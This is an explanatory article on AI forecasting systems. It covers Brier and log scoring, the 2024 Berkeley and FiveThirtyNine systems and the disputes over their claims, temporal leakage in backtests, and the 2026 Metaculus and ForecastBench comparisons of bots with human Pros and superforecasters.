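# AI forecasting systems as tools for better collective judgment

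## How does a language model forecast, and how close to people did the first strong system come?

An AI forecaster, or bot, is a computer system that assigns probabilities to future events. For example, it might give a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. It uses one or more large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software, called a scaffold, directs the models' searches and reasoning steps and combines their answers.

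These systems take over judgmental forecasting, in which a person weighs history, knowledge of the subject, rough calculation and intuition, and settles on a probability. Statistical forecasting fits a model to past data and does best where data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. Much of politics meets neither condition. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that an analyst who wants to know how the Syrian civil war will affect Syria's neighbours cannot observe thousands of Syrian civil wars. The earlier wars that might serve as precedents are few and unlike one another. In August 2023, Mellers and colleagues still doubted that people would hand such forecasts over to algorithms soon.

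### The human standard

Most of what researchers know about human skill at this task comes from tournaments. Someone who says that an event "might happen" may mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, and so can hardly turn out wrong, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observe. A tournament demands a number, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a large one, with questions on matters such as oil prices and naval clashes in Asian waters. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that gathered forecasts from volunteers, won it. (Tetlock and Mellers, who led the project, later co-founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts, so they have a stake in the standing of its methods.)

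The tournament supported two human standards, the crowd forecast and the superforecaster. A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of many people. It usually beats most of the individuals in the crowd because they hold different information and their random errors partly cancel. Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of the project's forecasters, whom it moved into elite teams each year. Some experts the project consulted thought these people had been lucky and would fall back toward the average, but Tetlock and colleagues found no such decline from one year to the next. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, later showed that small crowds of such forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times as large. It is less certain how far top forecasters also beat subject experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* identifies only one study, unpublished,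 that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

Even an ordinary crowd of forecasters is hard to beat. In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an employee of Metaculus, a website where anyone may forecast, found that groups of the 5 to 30 users with the best records never clearly beat the full crowd on the site's questions. The result depends on Metaculus's own measure of reputation, and the site picks its paid forecasters more carefully than the test picked its groups, but it explains why people who build AI forecasters use the crowd as their target.

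Human forecasts of this quality are slow and expensive, and most come with little or no explanation. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives these reasons for automating the work. A language model can process text quickly, draw on information about almost every subject and write out its reasoning. A reader can then inspect that reasoning, though Halawi, Zhang and colleagues say only that this helps one "(partially)" understand the forecast.

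### Scoring a probability

Researchers mostly compare forecasters using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Lower scores are better. Over many questions, a perfect forecaster averages 0, and one who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

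The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The "accuracy" that many papers report, which is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property. No forecaster can remove the second term. It is largest for toss-ups, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

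Forecasts should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone is not worth much, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving every question the same long-run average, which doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

A model with little skill can also get a good Brier score by giving low probabilities when most questions resolve "no". *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 model on 78 questions from a prediction market among Google employees. With a bare prompt, the model scored 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. But most of the questions resolved "no", and the model tended to give low probabilities on everything. Its average probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 0.86 instead of 1. When the researchers gave "yes" and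 "no" outcomes equal weight, the market did better, scoring 0.175 to the model's 0.196.

### From question to probability

Halawi and colleagues, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the first strong system and published it in February 2024. They first tested 14 language models without access to news. Most scored around 0.25 or worse, and the best, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. Their system puts a scaffold around models of this generation and works in the following order.

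1. **Queries.** GPT-4 writes search queries in two ways, directly from the question and by first splitting it into sub-questions. For an election, the direct route leads to polls, and the sub-questions lead also to campaign finances and the economy.
2. **Retrieval.** The scaffold sends the queries to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, and takes up to ten articles per query from each.
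3. **Filtering.** A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, reads each article's title and first 250 words and rates its relevance from 1 to 6. The scaffold drops anything rated 3 or lower.
4. **Summaries.** GPT-3.5 condenses each remaining article to about 100 words, keeping what bears on the question. The 15 most relevant summaries go forward.
5. **Reasoning.** GPT-4 works through a scratchpad, a fixed list of written steps. It restates the question, lists reasons for "no" and for "yes" with the strength of each, weighs them and writes down a first probability. Then it checks whether that number is too confident or too timid, considers how often such events happen in general, and gives a final answer.
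6. **Combination.** The scaffold collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different scratchpads and three from a specially trained version of it, and averages them.

On a sample of 169 articles, the filter caught 73% of those that GPT-4 judged relevant from the full text, and about a third of the articles it let through were irrelevant. The system uses the filter despite these errors because reading only the openings cuts the cost by about 70%.

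They call the average in the last step a trimmed mean, though it is not the usual kind. It halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divides the other half among the remaining five. If the six forecasts are 10, 12, 15, 15, 20 and 60%, the plain mean is 22% and their trimmed mean is about 18%. The choice of average made little difference on the questions they set aside for tuning, where their trimmed mean scored 0.1649, a plain mean 0.1656 and the individual forecasts 0.1676.

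Halawi and colleagues made the specially trained model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Examples of good forecasting were hard to find, so they had two models answer old questions many times, with varied articles and scratchpads. This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They kept those that scored better than the crowd had on the same question and date. That rule alone would teach overconfidence, because once an event has happened, a forecast of 99% always scores better than a crowd's 70%, however poor the reasoning behind it. So they also discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, and set the probability the model was to learn halfway between the generated forecast and the crowd's. The system therefore learned partly from the crowd it was compared with. The filtering left 13,253 examples, and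 the budget allowed training on the 6,000 most recent.

### The test

The test used 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. Almost two thirds came from Polymarket and Manifold, which are prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. This was a backtest, meaning that the answers were already known but the system was meant to see only earlier information. Later information can leak into such a test, and leaks of this kind became the centre of a dispute over another 2024 paper.

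Each question had up to five simulated forecast dates, spaced more closely near its opening. For a question open for 70 days, they fall at about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates were set using the official closing date rather than the day the answer came, because a question like "Will this happen by June?" closes early only if the event happens, so dates based on an early close would have revealed the answer. On each date the system could use articles published up to then, and its forecast was scored against the crowd's forecast from the same day. Pratt and colleagues note a drawback: the model's own knowledge stays fixed while people keep learning, so at later dates it must get all recent information through retrieval. If anything, this puts the system at a disadvantage against the crowd.

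| Forecaster, on the 914 test questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.250 |
| Best unaided model | 0.208 |
| System without fine-tuning or news retrieval | 0.206 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system combined, weighted 4 to 1 | 0.146 |

The unaided model trailed the crowd by 0.059 and the full system trailed it by 0.030, so the scaffold and the extra training closed about half the gap. The middle rows of the table show ablations, tests in which researchers remove a part to see what it contributed. Without news, the elaborate scratchpads scored 0.206, hardly better than a simple prompt. Adding news improved the score by 0.020, and fine-tuning improved it by a further 0.007. Most of the improvement came from finding and condensing recent articles, and very little from telling the model how to think.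 Similarly, Pratt and colleagues found that prompts copying the habits of good human forecasters, such as starting from base rates or arguing both sides, made PaLM 2's Brier score worse.

The system typically erred by hedging. One test question was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had just lost the speakership of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. On that final day, the system retrieved articles published the same day saying that he had announced nothing. It listed his uncertainty as a strong reason for "no" and his hints about leaving as a moderate reason for "yes", and gave a probability of 20%. The crowd gave 1%. He did not resign in time, so the system scored 0.04 and the crowd scored 0.0001. Halawi and colleagues suspect that this hedging comes from safety training, which teaches models to avoid overconfident statements. Because the system rarely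 gave low probabilities, its score cannot be due to a lean toward "no" like the one that inflated PaLM 2's score.

### Where the system beat the crowd, and where it helped

The authors also write in the abstract that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". On the tuning questions, they noticed that it did relatively well when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently and when the search found many articles. So they let it forecast on the test set only when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, on the first three of the five dates, and with at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met these conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247.

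The authors defend the selection on the ground that human forecasters also choose their questions. But the rule depends on the crowd's own forecast, so a system working alone could not apply it to a question that no crowd has considered. The result depends on this condition, since the crowd still led by 0.02 to 0.03 when the selection used only the early dates or only the well-covered questions. Keeping the questions on which the crowd was near 50% discards those on which it had learned the most. On the remaining questions, both the system and the crowd scored just under 0.25, little better than guessing 50% every time, and the difference of 0.007 between them is less than two standard errors.

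I find the last row of the table more persuasive as evidence of usefulness.

 The system was clearly the worse forecaster, yet mixing it with the crowd at one part to four improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. This can happen when two forecasters make different mistakes. If *c* is the crowd's error on a question and *s* the system's, the mixture's error is 0.8*c* + 0.2*s*, and its Brier score is the average of

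0.64*c*² + 0.04*s*² + 0.32*cs*.

The averages of *c*² and *s*² are the Brier scores of the crowd, 0.149, and the system, 0.179. If the system had repeated the crowd's errors with some noise added, the average of *cs* would also have been 0.149, and the mixture would have scored 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone. The reported 0.146 implies an average of about 0.136, so the system's errors partly offset the crowd's. The version without news or fine-tuning did not improve on the crowd, and its mixture scored 0.150. The full system's improvement, from 0.149 to 0.146, is small, about the size of the standard error on either score, but it came even though the system alone scored worse than the crowd.

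### How near is "near"?

The title describes the system as "approaching" human level, and the abstract says that it "nears the crowd aggregate". In September 2024 FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, objected to this wording in a post on the forum LessWrong. It disclosed that much of its own work would be obsolete if simple systems could forecast at a superhuman level. It called the paper high-quality and by far the best of the four it reviewed, but found its wording inconsistent. The paper calls a difference of more than 0.02 between bare models and the 50% baseline a large margin, yet describes the system as near the crowd when it trails by 0.03. FutureSearch argued that, by the paper's own standard, the main result could equally be described as a large margin remaining between the system and the crowd.

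The 0.03 gap is comparable to the difference between superforecasters and regular forecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives combined Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, a difference of 0.049. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and because research on the Good Judgment Project often uses a version of the Brier score that runs to 2, which doubles every figure. If these two scores are on that scale, the difference shrinks to about 0.025.

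To its credit, the Berkeley paper openly compared its system with a hard benchmark, the human crowd. A commenter under the post remarked that few individuals perform as well as the crowd. Scott Alexander had made the same point with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), citing his forecasting tournament, where the average of all entries ranked at the 95th percentile. He guessed that the Berkeley system would rank between the 90th and the 95th, though nobody had entered it. FutureSearch granted that AI forecasters of the time could be better than average or even experienced people, but thought it very unlikely that any came close to the crowd or to the top 2% on Metaculus.

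The critics have the stronger case on the size of the gap. "Approaching" fairly describes a system that covered half the distance, but "nears" suggests that little was left. Readers who take "the crowd" to mean the average person will instead underestimate the result. Some did, including a reader of the blog Marginal Revolution, quoted by FutureSearch, who called the aggregate human success rate "a pretty low bar".

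Replacing the fine-tuned GPT-4 with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, worsened the system's Brier score by only 0.003. Astral Codex Ten took this as a hint that forecasters built on GPT-5 or GPT-6 might improve only a little, but Halawi and colleagues expected better models to forecast better without special effort. Later systems have overtaken theirs. Lu (2025) reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that by July 2025 frontier models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on 464 Metaculus questions, though they were still well behind a group of experts.

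## Was the 2024 claim of a "superhuman" forecaster justified?

The Berkeley team claimed only to approach human level. Just over six months later, a team from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risks, claimed to have passed it. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented FiveThirtyNine, a bot that anyone could question for free. The name plays on FiveThirtyEight, the site founded by the political forecaster Nate Silver, who had recently said that AI was 15 or 20 years from superhuman forecasting.

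FiveThirtyNine is much simpler than the Berkeley system. It uses one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special training, prompted to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting. To produce a forecast, which takes seconds, GPT-4o writes search queries, condenses the articles they return into key facts, and weighs reasons for and against the event. It then adjusts for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, gives a first probability, checks it, and gives a final one.

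The team tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The bot scored 87.7% accuracy, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd scored 87.0%, a difference of about one question. Instead of relying on this difference, Phan and colleagues argued that the bot forecasts roughly as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine". This argument holds only if matching a crowd counts as "superhuman" and the bot did match one. That definition is debatable but causes little confusion once stated. The evidence that the bot matched the crowd was too weak to support the claim, and later checks produced evidence against it.

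### What "superhuman" meant

Phan and colleagues use "superhuman" to mean "around crowd level in accuracy", not better than people in every respect. They compare this to academics calling image classifiers superhuman on ImageNet, a standard set of test photographs, even though doctored images can fool those classifiers. They also call the bot "decidedly subhuman" in some ways. It gives forecasts even for questions that make no sense, and it misses news that has appeared only on the social network X. Its probabilities are not always consistent with one another, and it does poorly on recent events and on events about to resolve.

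In its September 2024 critique, FutureSearch reserved "superhuman" for a system that consistently outperforms the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good platform, and called a system that equals the crowd "human-level". One reader objected that this bar was unfairly high, since the crowd forecasts better than nearly everyone. FutureSearch replied that a few able and enthusiastic people forecast about as well as the crowd. Scott Alexander's tournament supports the reply, since about one entrant in twenty beat the average of all entries, though some no doubt did so by luck. "Crowd-level" would have described the claim exactly, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, did include the comparison with groups of human forecasters when he announced the bot on Twitter.

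### The score

Phan and colleagues do not define accuracy in the announcement. If they mean the usual share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, then forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same when the event happens. Two forecasters who each pick the right side on 87% of questions would have the same accuracy, even if one always gave the favoured outcome 51% and the other always gave it 87%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.243 and 0.113, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

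The stated margin of error of 1.4 points also looks too small. For a forecaster who is right about 87% of the time, the random selection of 177 questions alone produces a standard error of about 2.5 points. The team sampled five forecasts per question and averaged the scores, so the 1.4 may reflect only how much the bot's answers vary between runs. The test had too few questions to distinguish a bot that equals the crowd from one a few points worse.

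The technical report behind the announcement was four pages long. It included no significance test and gave little detail about how the team chose the questions. Readers had to learn from comments under a prediction market that a question apparently needed only 20 forecasters to qualify. The report's sentence about five forecasts was so ambiguous that FutureSearch at first thought the team had scored five random Metaculus users instead of the crowd, a charge it withdrew within days.

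Another of its objections is valid. The bot beat the crowd only after post-processing, which adjusts the probabilities after the model produces them. This is legitimate, but it can improve a crowd's forecasts too, so FutureSearch suggested asking whether the bot would still win if the human forecasts were adjusted the same way.

### Leaks from the future

To keep later information out of their backtest, Phan and colleagues restricted the search to articles published before a certain date and used questions that resolved after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data officially ended.

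Critics quickly found a flaw in the first. One critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of an example in the announcement, and limited the results to before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from April 2024. Besides using the search engine's date filter, the team's code looked for tags that record when a page last changed, and it discarded articles that obviously contained later information. A team member replied that they had screened for leaks more rigorously than the critics thought.

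Paleka and colleagues explain that such a filter is not enough, because it misses some leaks and can itself help the bot. Suppose an article first reported that an event was unlikely, and its publisher added a paragraph when the event happened. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version. The filter removes the article altogether, so the bot is not given that version.

The order of search results can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old and unaltered. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Search engines rank old pages using present-day information about what matters. If a war has since broken out, old articles that warned of it may rank above those that dismissed it.

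*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often later information gets past a search engine's date filter. The study took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and collected about 100 pages on each through Google, with the date limited to before the question opened. A language model then rated every page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint of the outcome, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. Some leaks came from material surrounding an article. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles contained no later information itself, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question.

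El Lahib and colleagues tested how leaks affect a score by having a model forecast 93 questions on which an answer had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only the clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly. The effect would be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because leaked pages are mixed with many clean ones, and these searches had no second filter like the Center's. But even a fraction of this effect could hide the gap between a mediocre forecaster and the crowd.

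The second safeguard, the training data cutoff, was also less reliable than it looked. Commenters cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) found that the model seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This is not conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the official cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

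### Trying the bot on other questions

It is hard to establish directly whether leaks raised FiveThirtyNine's score, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they describe inflated any published result. A simpler check is to run the bot on other questions. Danny Halawi, first author of the Berkeley paper, ran the Center's own code on 324 questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. It trailed the crowd by 0.054, while Halawi's own system had trailed its crowd by 0.030, though on different questions. Halawi had built a competing system, and one reader wanted someone else to repeat the check before relying on it. But this check was also a backtest, so any leaks in the search results would probably have helped the bot.

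Members of the public also tried the bot. In a test by the blog Astral Codex Ten, it gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027, and the same chance that it would have 100,000 in 2028. Another user got 35% for Iran having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but 30% for before 2040, which can't both be right because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The Center had admitted that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent. Critics pick examples like these because they are striking, so the examples are weak evidence of the bot's average performance.

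One outsider's trial came closer to a proper test because it used questions that were still open, so the answers could not have leaked to the bot. On 16 September 2024 a computational physicist gave the bot five such questions from Metaculus and five from Manifold, and noted the human forecasts beside its answers. The bot gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube by 1 October, while Metaculus gave 2%. It gave Jimmy Carter a 35% chance of reaching his hundredth birthday, two weeks away, while Manifold gave 95%. The bot's average score over the ten questions was about 0.35, where lower is better. That is worse than answering 50% every time, and the human forecasts averaged about 0.12. However, ten questions chosen by a sceptic are a very small sample, and most of them fell in the area where the Center had said the bot does poorly.

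The same tester gave the bot's prompt to ordinary ChatGPT without the news articles. The forecast changed only from 18% to 20% for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and from 85% to 70% for a Chinese Moon landing before 2050. If the articles often matter this little, FiveThirtyNine is nearly equivalent to GPT-4o alone, and the Berkeley tests had shown that unaided models of the previous generation were much less accurate than the crowd.

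These trials were possible only because the Center opened the bot to everyone. Astral Codex Ten doubted the claim but credited the team with the first high-quality AI forecaster free to the public.

### An earlier claim, without leaks

Leakage cannot explain every such result from that year. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, all about events that had not happened yet. It queried each model three times within 48 hours of a question's opening and took the median as the forecast of a "silicon crowd". The silicon crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper concluded that language models can rival a human crowd.

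With only 31 questions, a test can easily miss a real difference. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. They had not registered this test in advance, and their margin was 0.081 Brier points. FutureSearch calculated that this margin would make the human crowd, which scored 0.19, equivalent to a forecaster who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. It would also make a forecaster who knows every answer equivalent to one who gives about 72% to everything that happens and 28% to everything that does not. Because the margin is wider than the crowd's whole advantage over guessing, the test cannot show that the models matched the crowd.

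The human standard was also weaker than it sounds. The tournament's 925 forecasters include everyone who made at least one forecast over three months, and the researchers compared the models with the crowd's median from the first days of each question, before many of those people had made a forecast. However, nine of the 12 models had no internet access, so the silicon crowd had little recent news to draw on. When the study appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2024 as *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), its abstract called the two crowds "statistically indistinguishable" and no longer mentioned equivalence. That wording is accurate, but the finding is modest because it rests on only 31 questions.

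### What a sound test requires

The choice of questions can give away answers in a backtest even if the search results leak nothing. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025, and that all its questions have resolved, can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the Berkeley test had resolved early in this way. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

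A good backtest score may also fail to carry over to live forecasting. A bot that finds the crowd's forecast online can match the crowd by copying it, which shows no forecasting skill and would not help where no crowd exists. Luck can affect the score too, because many outcomes depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts American policy for 2025 from September 2024. It should average over both possible winners of the presidential election, but if it recklessly assumes one winner, it will rank first half the time. Testing over several separate periods prevents any single event from deciding the result.

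Researchers have since built tighter backtests. In 2025 FutureSearch released one that lets a bot read only copies of web pages saved before the questions resolved, so the bot can't see later edits. But the system still uses live Google search to rank the pages, and El Lahib and colleagues note that present-day knowledge can therefore still affect which ones come first. Older or simpler ranking methods would avoid this but give worse search results.

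Only questions about events that have not happened yet remove the problem entirely, and they take weeks or months to resolve. A test also needs a proper scoring rule and enough questions to detect a gap of a few hundredths of a Brier point. All forecasters should answer the same questions, or their scores need to be adjusted for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* makes this adjustment by giving less credit for a good score on an easy question.

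The human forecasts in these comparisons need as much scrutiny as the AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to a later claim of parity with superforecasters because the human forecasts came from people who worked largely alone in July 2024 and had little chance to update. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but any claim of parity means little unless readers know who the human forecasters were and whether they could discuss and revise their forecasts.

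Metaculus offered the Center a test of this kind in 2024. One of its employees replied to the announcement by inviting Hendrycks to enter a bot in Metaculus's live tournament and promising to pay for the model's use.

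## How do AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters now?

The live tournament to which Metaculus invited the Center now belongs to a series called FutureEval, which offers the most careful comparison of bots with strong human forecasters. In summer 2026 a team of the best bots scored almost the same as a team of Pros, the forecasters whom Metaculus selects and pays for their strong records. A year earlier the bots had been far behind. (Metaculus sells forecasting by its Pros, so it has a stake in their standing.)

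### Ten bots against ten Pros

Each season Metaculus asks bots about events that have not happened yet, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so the answers cannot leak. Ten Pros forecast on some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see or copy their forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of these.

Metaculus picks the ten bots for the comparison by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer. If it used the shared questions, it would partly be picking bots that got lucky on them, and that luck would inflate the bots' result. For each yes-or-no question, it scores the median of the ten bots' forecasts against the median of the Pros' forecasts.

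The scoring starts from the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper. If the bots gave that outcome probability *b* and the Pros gave it *p*, the head-to-head score is

100 × (ln *b* − ln *p*) = 100 × ln(*b*/*p*).

Zero means equality, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, which corresponds to a ratio *b*/*p* of about 0.82. Where the Pros gave 60% to what then happened, the bots typically gave 49%. (Numeric questions use a version of the score for continuous quantities, so the translation is only a guide.)

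The scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the summer, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column translates each score the same way.

| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast where Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
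| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

Over the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear progress against the Pros. The series has no score for fall 2025, but by spring 2026 most of the gap had closed.

The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, about 93 or 94 of every 100 such tournaments would show a difference at least this large. This does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the rough interval in the table. The Pros could be six points better, about a third of their lead in mid-2025, or the bots could be six points better. This interval is wider than the one for spring, so the summer score is weaker evidence of near-equality even though it is closer to zero.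 The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

A single question can also move these averages a good deal. If the Pros give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions, that lowers their average by 2.3, which is more than the gap in spring. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions that season, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots came out ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

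Individual Pros still tend to outperform individual bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Bots do better in teams. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Larger teams did worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, roughly the bots' level in 2024. The median of so many forecasts is close to the typical bot's forecast, and the typical bot is much weaker than the best ten. Dozens of the entries are Metaculus's own bots, which run one short prompt on various models, some of them old. Bots that rely on the same few models and news services probably also make many of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Metaculus's human crowd, by contrast, did about as well as small groups of its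 best members.

### The comparison with superforecasters

Metaculus's Pros and Good Judgment's certified Superforecasters are different groups. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only leaderboard that compares AI with Superforecasters. Half of its questions are "market questions", taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar platforms. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

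In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the startup Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). So were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

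The human forecasts in this comparison are the July 2024 ones that Good Judgment objected to, which 39 superforecasters made on a single day. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment also objects that the newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions as these forecasters. The institute confirmed that the questions do not overlap, and it warns that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable as the human forecasts age. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest with the same questions, starting time and information, and writes that no leading AI lab has accepted his firm's invitation to one. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and is building AI forecasting tools, so it has an interest on both sides.

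Market questions raise another problem, because ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices, and asks whether the top systems forecast independently at all. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), therefore compared the entrants with the market. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after the analysis allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entrants will look good by luck. Dominus describes the benchmark as "the price they were handed", but the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is slightly harder to beat because it reflects ten more days of news.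 Against the older price that entrants were shown, about a quarter of the systems on the public leaderboard did better than they would have done by copying that price, though Dominus did not test whether luck explains this.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each would pass an ordinary significance test that ignored the other 525 entrants. Dominus argues that it is fair to treat these two separately because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it led the leaderboard, which was based on much of the same data.

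Plain models forecast much better when they are given market prices. On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged, so on balance their own reasoning made their forecasts less accurate than the price.

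The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026, and no result appears to have come out by early December.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have had their most visible successes in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. The British startup Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). AI systems then took the top two places in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), and an AI won for the first time.

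A Cup has only about fifty questions. The spring comparison with the Pros had twice as many, and still could not show which of two teams was better when their averages differed by a point or two. Only two of the spring Cup's top ten human forecasters were in the top ten when Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings in July. Some of that turnover must be luck, and the winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has usually had some luck too.

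Rankings among all entrants also make bots look better than they are, since most people answer only some of the questions. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that its own simple bot, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, but only 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

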